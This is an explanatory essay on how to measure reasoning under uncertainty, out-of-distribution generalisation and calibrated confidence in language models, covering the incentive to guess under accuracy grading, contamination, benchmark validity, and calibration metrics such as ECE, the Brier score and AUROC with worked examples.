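# Measuring reasoning under uncertainty, out-of-distribution generalisation and calibrated self-assessment in language models

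## The three abilities and the terms used to describe them

A language model is a computer program that receives text, such as a question or an instruction, and writes what comes next. Researchers and companies mostly compare these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. Accuracy is a poor guide to three abilities that matter a good deal outside tests. The first is reasoning under uncertainty, which means drawing sensible conclusions when the evidence leaves the answer open. The second is out-of-distribution generalisation, which means coping with situations unlike the training data. The third is calibrated self-assessment, which means reporting a confidence that matches the chance of being right.

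A doctor reasons under uncertainty when a patient has a fever, a headache and a slightly stiff neck, but no test results yet. Flu is far more common than meningitis, but meningitis can kill within a day. A good doctor considers both, orders the test that would tell them apart, and changes course when the result comes back. Until the result arrives, the evidence does not settle the diagnosis, so an observer can judge only how the doctor weighs the possibilities and what the doctor does next.

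For out-of-distribution generalisation, think of Mao, a card game whose players refuse to tell newcomers the rules. The newcomer plays a card, receives a penalty, guesses why, and tries something else. (Mao itself would make a weak test of a language model, because websites explain its usual rules. A house rule that somebody invented last night would make a better one.)

Calibrated self-assessment applies when someone asks a model a question and then asks how sure it is. Suppose the model says a local bridge opened in 1894 and puts its chance of being right at 60%. To judge whether 60% was a good estimate, we need many answers that the model rated at 60%, not just this one, and a count of how many were correct.

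### How a language model produces an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 7%, and thousands of other tokens the remaining 3%. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because of this random draw, called sampling, the same question can get different answers.

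The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Post-training then adjusts the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can check. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pre-training supplies no labels for true and false, only examples of fluent language whose overall pattern the model has to approximate. Models learn spelling because it follows consistent patterns, but no pattern would let them predict a stranger's birthday.

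Reasoning models, a newer kind of language model, write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answers at once says "sugar cube" and then justifies it line by line. A reasoning model checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and picks the coffee bean. The steps are made of tokens, which the software samples in the same way, and the model computes each new token from the text so far, including the steps already written.

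These token probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is to come next, so they don't directly measure the model's confidence that an answer is correct. For example, "3 July" and "July 3" split the probability between them even though they are the same answer. Once a reasoning model has written "so it must be coffee", the word "coffee" will almost certainly follow as its answer, whether or not it is right.

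### Chance and ignorance

Uncertainty is aleatoric (from *alea*, Latin for a die) when the outcome depends on chance, and epistemic (from the Greek for knowledge) when whoever is answering lacks a fact. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two questions: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili should give each answer a 50% probability in both cases. A dictionary would tell them that "kichwa" means head, but the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that no extra context or training data would let a language model improve on 50% for a fair coin.

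A good answer therefore looks different in the two cases. For the coin, "50%" is a complete answer. Replying "I don't know" would leave out useful information, and searching the web would add nothing. The other case is a date the model has no record of. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of its first author's birthday, which the model is asked to give only if it knows it. Giving each day of the year a 1 in 365 chance would be honest but unhelpful. A good response is to admit the gap or look the date up, and the worst is to state a specific day confidently.

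Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to someone who must answer immediately. It matters when that person can decline to answer, wait or look for more information.

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) describes a test for whether uncertainty comes from chance or ignorance. It uses a small model and made-up questions, each with a marker for one or the other. The experimenters put a copy of the question, with an answer attached, before the real one. The supplied answer should change the model's prediction if the uncertainty comes from ignorance, but not if it comes from chance, because a fair coin landing heads once is no reason to expect heads on the next toss.

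Many questions involve both ignorance and chance. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of a coin of unknown bias that its owner has flipped only a few times. More flips will reduce the owner's ignorance about whether the coin favours heads, but the next flip will still be a matter of chance. A single probability may not show how much of the uncertainty comes from each source. In a weather example that Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote, a forecaster may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may say 20% with hardly any data. The 20% forecast should change more when new data arrive, even though it sounds more definite.

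The boundary between chance and ignorance is less firm than the coin example suggests. Once a coin has landed under someone's palm, uncertainty about the result is a case of ignorance. Measuring one more feature of each case can also make an apparently random pattern predictable. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* that the standard definitions contradict one another. They imagine a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two theories, which for a coin would be that it always lands heads or that it always lands tails. Under one definition the learner's ignorance is at its maximum, because the two theories disagree completely, while under another it is close to zero, because only two theories are left.

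They also argue that the distinction is less clear in conversation. A program can't resolve an ambiguous question if it must answer immediately, but it may be able to if it can ask what the user meant. For example, "When did Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone come out?" could be about the book or the film. This example comes from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), which calls this sort of ambiguity epistemic and a model's own lack of knowledge aleatoric. That is the reverse of the usual labels, so plain words are safer here. The objection about conversation is a good one, but testers can address it by fixing in advance what the model may ask or look up. It is then fairly clear which uncertainties the model could have removed.

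### What counts as out-of-distribution

A long-standing way to test a machine learning model is to shuffle the data, train the model on one part and test it on the rest. Because the two parts resemble each other, the model can do well by relying on shortcuts that fail on other data. An out-of-distribution test deliberately uses data that differs from the training data.

Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, set out the ways of breaking it. Write x for an input and y for its correct answer. The probability of meeting the pair is

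p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x),

that is, how often the input turns up, times how often that answer is the correct one for it. If only p(x) changes between training and test, the inputs are new but the rule linking them to answers holds (covariate shift). If only p(y | x) changes, familiar inputs call for different answers (label shift). The phrase "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. When both factors change, the shift is a full one.

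For language models, it helps to distinguish three cases: new wording, new combinations and new rules. New wording changes how a problem is presented but not the problem itself, as when a sum about apples becomes a sum about invoices. A new combination puts known parts together in an unfamiliar way, as when a child who knows "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" first hears "jump twice". A new rule changes which answer is right. For example, in a chess variant where bishops and knights swap moves, the board looks the same, but the best move under standard rules may be illegal. Success in one of these cases is weak evidence of success in the others.

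When a test uses a new rule, its designers also have to decide how the model will learn it. Hupkes and colleagues observe that if the same input simply has one answer in training and another in the test, it is unclear what good behaviour would be. Stating the rule in the question removes this difficulty, but it also turns the task into following an unusual instruction. Having the model discover the rule by trial and error, as in the card game Mao, tests a different ability.

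All of this assumes that the tester knows what the model was trained on, which outsiders rarely do for the large models most people use. The training data come from across the internet, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes disclosure about them as limited and inconsistent. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for studies that assume, without checking, that the training and test data differ. A puzzle that its inventor thinks is new may closely resemble one already posted on a forum. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data, and it is hard to rule out when nobody outside the company can inspect that data.

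One way round this is to use a model small enough to control. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes training a model from scratch, character by character, on TinyStories, a collection of stories written by GPT-4. The experimenters then misspelt a chosen share of the words, with one typo in each. Since the original stories should contain no typos, the misspelt words are almost certainly unlike the training data. But this is a toy setting, and the results may not hold for a large model reading a legal contract.

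*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, explains that broad training makes more of the world familiar to a model, but also makes a benchmark more likely to resemble something the model has already seen. A model that looks robust for that reason may still fail when the goal, the tools or the form of the conversation changes. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal distinguish four meanings of the term and ask researchers to state which shift they mean. That seems right, because "out-of-distribution" alone conveys very little, while a reader can check a claim that test data differ from the training data in vocabulary or in rules.

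### Calibration, and how the abilities come apart

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly but states 99% confidence every time is accurate and overconfident, because its user expects one mistake where there are ten. A model that answers only 30 correctly and states 30% every time is weak but well calibrated. Even so, a user can't tell from its constant 30% which answers are right. This second model has no discrimination, which is the degree to which confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

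Kalai and colleagues mention a more extreme case, a program that assigns the same probability to every possible text. It has no knowledge of the language, yet it is calibrated by their measure. A little knowledge can make self-assessment harder. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer a question in Māori with "I don't know", whereas a model with some knowledge of it has to assess how far that knowledge extends.

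The other abilities can also occur separately. A model may correctly calculate that three flips of a fair coin give exactly two heads with probability 3/8, yet be badly wrong about how often its own calculations fail. It may also be well calibrated on school chemistry but wildly overconfident in a game that wasn't in its training data, because it learned when to say "80%" on familiar kinds of question.

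A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near its ceiling that it no longer separates them. If their scores bunch together well below the ceiling, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls this stagnation instead. The harness is the software around a model in a test, and it controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. An agent is a model that acts through tools, and its score reflects both the model and the harness, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes.

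Because sampling makes results vary, testers often run each task several times. Pass@k is the chance of success in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k is the chance of success in all k. If a model succeeds in 75% of independent attempts, its pass@3 is about 98% and its pass^3 is about 42%.

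## Why a high accuracy score is weak evidence

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 40% chance of being right therefore gains 0.4 points on average by guessing, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to train it to guess.

### The incentive to guess

Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, a model's best guess scores better on average than declining to answer, whatever the model believes about the answer. Declining always scores zero, while at least one possible answer must have some chance of being correct, even if that chance is only 1 in 365. A model with web search still has this incentive to guess whenever the search finds nothing useful.

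Suppose two models can correctly answer the same 60 questions out of 100. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40. The second guesses on all 40 and gets eight right. Its accuracy is higher, 68% to 60%, even though it gave 32 wrong answers and the first model gave none.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

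Kalai and colleagues (2025) also checked how ten widely used tests score the answer "I don't know". Nine give it no credit, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). The exception is WildBench, where a language model marks each response from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains invented facts. Ten is a small sample, and "I don't know" isn't a natural reply in every test. IFEval, for instance, uses a program to check whether the model followed instructions. But popular leaderboards use these tests, so the tests influence which models developers choose to release.

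The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to take points away for errors. If an answer has probability p of being right and an error costs L points, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)L.

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is worthwhile only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A tester who wants answers only above some confidence t sets t = L/(1 + L), which rearranges to

L = t/(1 − t).

The penalty for an error is 1 point at a required confidence of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for the 75% case. At 3 points per error, the guess with a 40% chance of being right loses 1.4 points on average, since 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4. Giving t points for an abstention, where t is the required confidence, and nothing for an error creates the same incentive on a different scale.

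Exams have long used such penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state the penalty and that mainstream benchmarks adopt it, because a few specialist tests for invented facts can't outweigh dozens that reward guessing. If the penalty is unstated, a model that guesses often may rank first under one penalty and a model that often declines to answer under another. When questions state the penalty, a single model can adjust how readily it answers and do well under both.

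Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way of reducing errors on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers twice, compares the two answers, and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, so a developer choosing by accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method improved the average score of all four models at every penalty for wrong answers that was tried. The result at a penalty of zero is weaker evidence, because in that case the experimenters replaced the abstention step with a choice of the better answer.

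One objection is that models may ignore the stated number. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment in which abstention hardly changed with the penalty, and another in which an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. The four models in the SimpleQA trial did abstain more as the required confidence rose, so the effect probably depends on the model and the wording. A poor score could therefore mean that the model misjudges what it knows, or that it judges well but fails to apply the rule.

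Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they question a chatbot. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test that accounts for this, using products that search a set of documents before answering. The experimenters asked questions without stating a threshold, then deducted 4 points per error, so that answering was worthwhile only at 80% confidence or more. This shows how the products respond to an ordinary user. But a product whose makers set its threshold at 60% loses points for that choice, even if its confidence is accurate.

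Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports a commercial objection from Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield. Xing expects users to abandon a chatbot that admits ignorance even 30% of the time, and better uncertainty estimates to raise computing costs. Both may be true, and they might deter companies from selling a cautious model, but researchers can still test which models are cautious.

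I think the more serious limitation is that the scheme recognises only right, wrong and "I don't know".

"Sometime in autumn" is a useful reply to a question about a birthday, but it scores zero if the answer key has an exact date. A long biography with one wrong date counts as an error, just like one that is wrong throughout. If a model is told to answer only when it is more than 75% confident, its answer doesn't show whether its confidence was 76% or 99%.

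### Questions with one certain answer

Better grading can't measure reasoning under uncertainty if the questions require no judgement. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score and 40.7% used only exact matching. Exact matching, which compares the model's answer with a stored one, suits questions with a single settled answer.

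In a test scored by accuracy, a question about a patient with a fever, a headache and a slightly stiff neck needs one correct answer. The question writer could add details until only one diagnosis fits, but this removes the uncertainty. The writer could instead record "flu" as the answer because the patient turned out to have flu. A model that answers "flu" without considering meningitis would then get full marks, while a model that puts flu at 90% and orders a test for meningitis might get none.

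The 81.3% figure is only indirect evidence, because questions scored by exact match can still involve uncertainty. The correct answer can be a probability with a definite value, such as 3/8 for exactly two heads in three fair coin flips, or it can be "can't tell". *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) quotes a question from BBQ, a test of social bias, in which Maria and John often go to the gym together and the model must choose who is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable". This tests whether a model notices that evidence is missing, but not whether it can weigh conflicting evidence.

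### Contamination

A model may also be right because it saw the test questions in training. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) describes a milder form of contamination, where the training data contain only the benchmark's practice questions. A model that has seen 10,000 school maths problems may complete the next one by following a familiar pattern, while a model that has seen only three may have to reason through it.

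A benchmark can lose its value even if its questions never leak into training data. Bean and colleagues point out that when developers keep adjusting their methods to raise one score, those methods become tailored to that test.

Anyone with access to the training data can search it for the questions, although a search for exact wording will miss a paraphrase or a translation. Outsiders have to look for indirect signs, such as whether the model can reproduce a canary string, a unique run of characters that a benchmark's makers can put in its files. If it can, the files were probably in its training data, but a failure to reproduce the string proves little, because people may have copied the questions without it.

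Testers can also write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. Bean and colleagues cite significant drops in earlier models' scores on new questions resembling GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and consider contamination the likely cause. Scores can also drop because the new questions are harder, so the comparison works only if the two sets match in difficulty.

No single figure describes how far contamination inflates scores. If a share c of the questions has leaked, and the model gets all of those right and a share a of the rest, its score is

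c + (1 − c)a.

If 20% of the questions have leaked and models answer all of those correctly, a model whose true accuracy is 50% scores 60%, and one whose true accuracy is 90% scores 92%. The leak inflates the weaker model's score by ten points and the stronger model's by two, so the models look more alike than they are.

Testers can keep the questions off the internet, but if they send them to a model on a company's servers, they have to trust the company not to save them. Questions about events after the model's training data ends avoid that problem, but newer models may have trained on data covering those events, and a model with web search may look up the answers. A program can generate an endless supply of new questions, but a model can still learn the template behind them.

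Google DeepMind has tried to remove the need for trust between the evaluator and the company. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test in which the model answers questions inside a protected computing environment. The evaluator can't see the model's internal numbers, the company can't see the questions, and both sides can confirm this through cryptographic checks. The software came from the non-profit OpenMined. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from an older generation. AVERI, which audits AI, tested it on unreleased questions from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions. In a 2024 trial of the same software, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security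 Institute used only public material.

The pilot shows that a company and an evaluator can run such a test with material that both want to protect. This setup stops the company from collecting questions during the test, but it can't show that the training data didn't already contain anything similar.

### Audits of what benchmarks measure

A secret and fairly graded test may still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures, and it is the main subject of the review by Bean and colleagues. They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024 and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used a language model to narrow these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected the final 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

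Of the papers reviewed, 78.2% defined the ability they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure. The choice of questions can also be a problem. Exams that forbid calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score on them doesn't predict how well a model will handle numbers that are harder to work with.

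These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. It mostly records how well papers justify their tests, and a paper can justify a good test poorly.

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the scores. Two "reasoning" tests often ranked the models about as similarly as a "reasoning" test and a "knowledge" test did. If the two kinds of test measured different abilities, the two reasoning tests should have agreed more. Whether two tests were scored the same way (multiple choice, exact matching or marking by another language model) predicted similar rankings better than whether they were supposed to measure the same ability.

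This doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same in language models. Among children, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Similarly, newer and larger models may improve at many unrelated things at once, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't correct for general ability. Still, a buyer who already knows a model's score on a knowledge test learns little more from its score on a test labelled "reasoning".

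Errors in a benchmark's answer key matter most when scores are high. In the paper on Humanity's Last Exam, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), a consortium of contributors led by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI reports that models now exceed 90% on MMLU, a popular test of knowledge across many subjects. Suppose 5% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly would score 95%, so a model that scores 98% must have reproduced some of the errors, perhaps because it memorised them.

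Wrong answers in the key also make progress look smaller. Suppose two models get 92% and 96% of the sound questions right, so the better one makes half as many errors. If the other 5% of the test's questions are faulty and both models lose every point on them, they score 87.4% and 91.2%, and the better model appears to make only 30% fewer errors. Nwadike and colleagues cite audits in which correcting ambiguous questions and wrong keys changed scores and even rankings. Scores also vary by chance. On 1,000 questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way.

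### From a score to an ability

Competence is what a system is able to do, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. The distinction comes from linguistics, where a slip of the tongue isn't proof that the speaker doesn't know the grammar. A claim that a model "can reason" or "can't reason" is about competence, but a benchmark records performance.

A model can answer a test question correctly by using a shortcut. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of an MMLU question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model needs only to recall the term "appeal to ignorance". In a question from another test, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and a model can find the right option, "populated areas", just from the link between "people" and "populated". These shortcuts don't matter to a user who will only ask similar questions, but they make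 the score weak evidence that the model can work through an unfamiliar problem in several steps.

A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts, it answered 2 or 3. But the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. V3's mistake is therefore poor evidence that it can't count, though R1's success doesn't prove that V3 can.

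Formatting can have a similar effect. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, a large public comparison of models. On ten benchmarks the average correlation was 0.74, where 1 means identical rankings. On four others, which required a free-form answer to match a stored label exactly, it was only 0.25, probably because HELM had shown the models examples of the expected format and Desai and colleagues had not. The figures are rough because only three models appeared in both comparisons, but the researchers thought the problem serious enough to drop those four benchmarks.

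A high score is weaker evidence of an ability the more easily a model without that ability could get it. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to be able to reason about some kind of problem or to rely on a shortcut. If 95% of models with the ability would pass the test, but 80% of models with the shortcut would too, a pass raises the tester's confidence that the model can reason only from 50% to 54%, since 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80) is about 0.54. If only 5% of the shortcut models would pass, the same result raises it to 95%. The second test may be no harder for a model with the ability, because it only needs questions on which the shortcut usually fails.

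The claim therefore determines what a tester has to rule out. Bean and colleagues recommend several of the checks below, such as testing background knowledge separately and allowing retries when the format is strict.

| Result | Explanation to rule out | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The model remembers the answer | Write new questions of equal difficulty |
| Success | The answer options give it away | Show the options without the question |
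| Success | The harness did the hard part | Run a much weaker model in the same harness |
| Failure | The model lacks a background fact | Supply the fact, or test it separately |
| Failure | The answer is right but in the wrong format | Allow a retry, or have a person read it |
| Failure | The model ran out of space to answer | Raise the limit, or accept a shorter form |
| Failure | The answer key is wrong | Have experts mark the question again |

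Repeating a test helps with only some of these problems. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors, which vary between attempts, from systematic errors, which recur. More attempts average out the random errors but not the systematic ones, so a model that misreads a question the same way each time will look consistently incapable. Repetition is more useful when a model succeeds occasionally. One success in 50 attempts, if guessing and memory can't explain it, shows that the model can solve the problem, but not reliably.

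## How the quality of a confidence estimate is scored

To score a model's confidence, a tester needs to know how confident the model was in each answer and whether the answer was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most benchmarks already supply both. But in the technical reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, they found scores on dozens of benchmarks and no calibration results.

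Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 at 90% confidence and 50 at 60% confidence. It gets 35 of the first group right and 30 of the second. Its accuracy is 65% and its mean confidence is 75%, so overall it is overconfident by ten percentage points. The answers at 60% are perfectly calibrated, so all of the excess comes from the answers at 90%, of which only 70% are right.

### Expected calibration error and the choice of bins

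Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Each group counts in proportion to its size:

ECE = (50/100) × |0.70 − 0.90| + (50/100) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10.

The vertical bars mean that only the size of a gap counts, not its direction. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each group and also shows the direction, because overconfident groups fall below the diagonal.

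The example has only two confidence levels, so each forms its own group. When a model gives many different values, testers sort them into ranges called bins, and the choice of bins can change the result. Suppose 40 of the 50 answers given at 60% confidence had been right instead of 30. With separate bins, the 60% group is underconfident by 20 points and the other group is overconfident by 20, so the ECE is 0.20. With a single bin from 50% to 100%, mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the ECE is zero.

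Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem. If a bin holds one answer given at 70%, the gap is 30 points when the answer is right and 70 when it is wrong, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of 42 points in such bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that the number of bins that gives the least biased estimate grows with the number of answers. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) describes two schemes testers can choose between, bins of equal width and bins that hold equal numbers of answers. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes replacing the bins with a classification program that learns how accuracy varies with confidence, though the estimate then depends on how well the program learns.

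Language models make the problem worse because they mostly give a few round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Most bins are therefore empty or nearly empty, and shifting one boundary past a common value can move a large share of the answers into a different bin.

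### The Brier score and why it rewards honesty

The Brier score doesn't need bins. It is the mean of (c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. In the example, the squared errors are 0.01 for a right answer at 90%, 0.81 for a wrong one at 90%, 0.16 for a right one at 60% and 0.36 for a wrong one at 60%, so the score is

(35 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.245.

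The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting what it believes. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states c, the expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The expected Brier score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), where c is the model's stated confidence and p is the probability that its answer is right. Lower scores are better. The stated confidence affects only the first term, which is zero when c equals p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 90% gives 0.25.

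Not every plausible rule has this property. If the score were the absolute difference between c and z, reporting an honest 70% for the same answer would give an expected error of 0.42, while reporting a dishonest 100% would give only 0.30. A model trained on this rule would learn to exaggerate its confidence. ECE reduces to the same rule when every bin holds a single answer.

When answers fall into groups with the same stated confidence, the Brier score splits into three parts:

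Brier score = reliability − resolution + outcome variance.

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better, despite the name. In the example it is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0² = 0.02. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy of 65%, and higher is better. Here it is 0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.05² = 0.0025. Outcome variance depends only on overall accuracy, and is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Reliability minus resolution plus outcome variance is 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245.

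A model that gives the same 100 answers but reports 65% confidence every time has an ECE of zero. Its reliability and resolution are also zero, so its Brier score is 0.2275, better than the original model's 0.245, even though its confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The original model's confidence does distinguish them slightly, which lowers its score by 0.0025, but it overstates the difference, which raises the score by 0.02. Real models can also do this badly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that several of 15 frontier models had worse Brier scores than a "calibrated-random" baseline, despite reasonable accuracy.

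### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. For every possible confidence cut-off, the curve plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half.

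The example contains 65 × 35 = 2,275 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 700 pairs, the wrong answer does in 450, and the other 1,125 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (700 + 562.5)/2,275, or about 0.555. A model that always gives 65% confidence scores 0.5, the same as chance, and a model that gives every right answer higher confidence than every wrong one scores 1.

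Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration in practice, because a model can inflate all its confidences by the same amount without changing its AUROC. The objection is fair for someone who sees only a single percentage, but inflated confidences are easier to correct than poor discrimination. A developer who has marked enough similar answers can replace every "90%" with "70%", which makes the example model perfectly calibrated. Changing the confidences while keeping the answers in the same order cannot raise its AUROC.

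A risk-coverage curve shows how a model's error rate changes when it declines the questions it is least confident about. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines coverage as the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk as the error rate among those answers. To draw the curve, the tester starts with the most confident answers and gradually adds less confident ones. In the example, answering only when confidence is 90% gives a coverage of 50% and a risk of 30%. Answering everything gives a risk of 35%, so declining half the questions lowers the risk by only five percentage points.

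The area under this curve (AURC) summarises it in one number, and lower is better. The AURC is about 0.315 for the example model and 0.35 for a model with no discrimination. Even perfect sorting leaves errors at full coverage, so the best possible value at 65% accuracy is about 0.07, not zero. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) therefore reports how far the AURC exceeds the best possible value.

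| Measure | Question | Example model | Always says 65% | Example model, with 90% lowered to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | How often is the model right? | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| ECE (lower is better) | Do the percentages match how often the answers are right? | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | How close are the confidences to the outcomes? | 0.245 | 0.2275 | 0.225 |
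| AUROC (higher is better) | Does the model give its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones? | 0.555 | 0.5 | 0.555 |
| AURC (lower is better) | How many errors remain if the model answers only when it is most confident? | 0.315 | 0.35 | 0.315 |

### Comparing models with different accuracy

Suppose two models say 90% every time, and one is right 65% of the time and the other 85%. Their ECEs are 0.25 and 0.05, and their Brier scores are 0.29 and 0.13. The more accurate model looks far better calibrated, although both have the same habit of saying 90%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, use this kind of case to argue that raw calibration scores mix up two things. If every answer has confidence q and a share a of the answers is right, the Brier score is

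q² + a(1 − 2q),

which falls as accuracy rises whenever q is above 50%. In 40 comparisons between pairs of models, a larger lead in accuracy tended to go with a larger lead in ECE (the correlation was −0.67).

Their remedy, Accuracy-Controlled Evaluation (ACE), compares two models in three ways. Instance alignment keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Distribution alignment keeps all the questions but weights the answers so that both models have the same effective accuracy. To bring the 85% model down to 65%, each right answer gets a weight of 0.65/0.85 ≈ 0.76 and each wrong one a weight of 0.35/0.15 ≈ 2.33. Both models then have an ECE of 0.25. In candidate alignment, both models rate a pool of their combined answers.

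Yang and colleagues applied ACE to small and large versions of the same models, and to the same models with more and less written reasoning, using five benchmarks and three ways of obtaining a confidence estimate. Alignment reversed the ranking in 0% to 53% of the size comparisons, depending on the method, and in up to 65% of the reasoning comparisons. Two unrelated rankings of a pair would disagree half the time, so at the upper end of that range the raw scores were no guide to the aligned ones. Reversals were much more common when the models' accuracies differed by more than ten points.

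All the models had publicly available weights, and some, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, date from 2024. The arithmetic still applies to current models, but the reversal rates may not.

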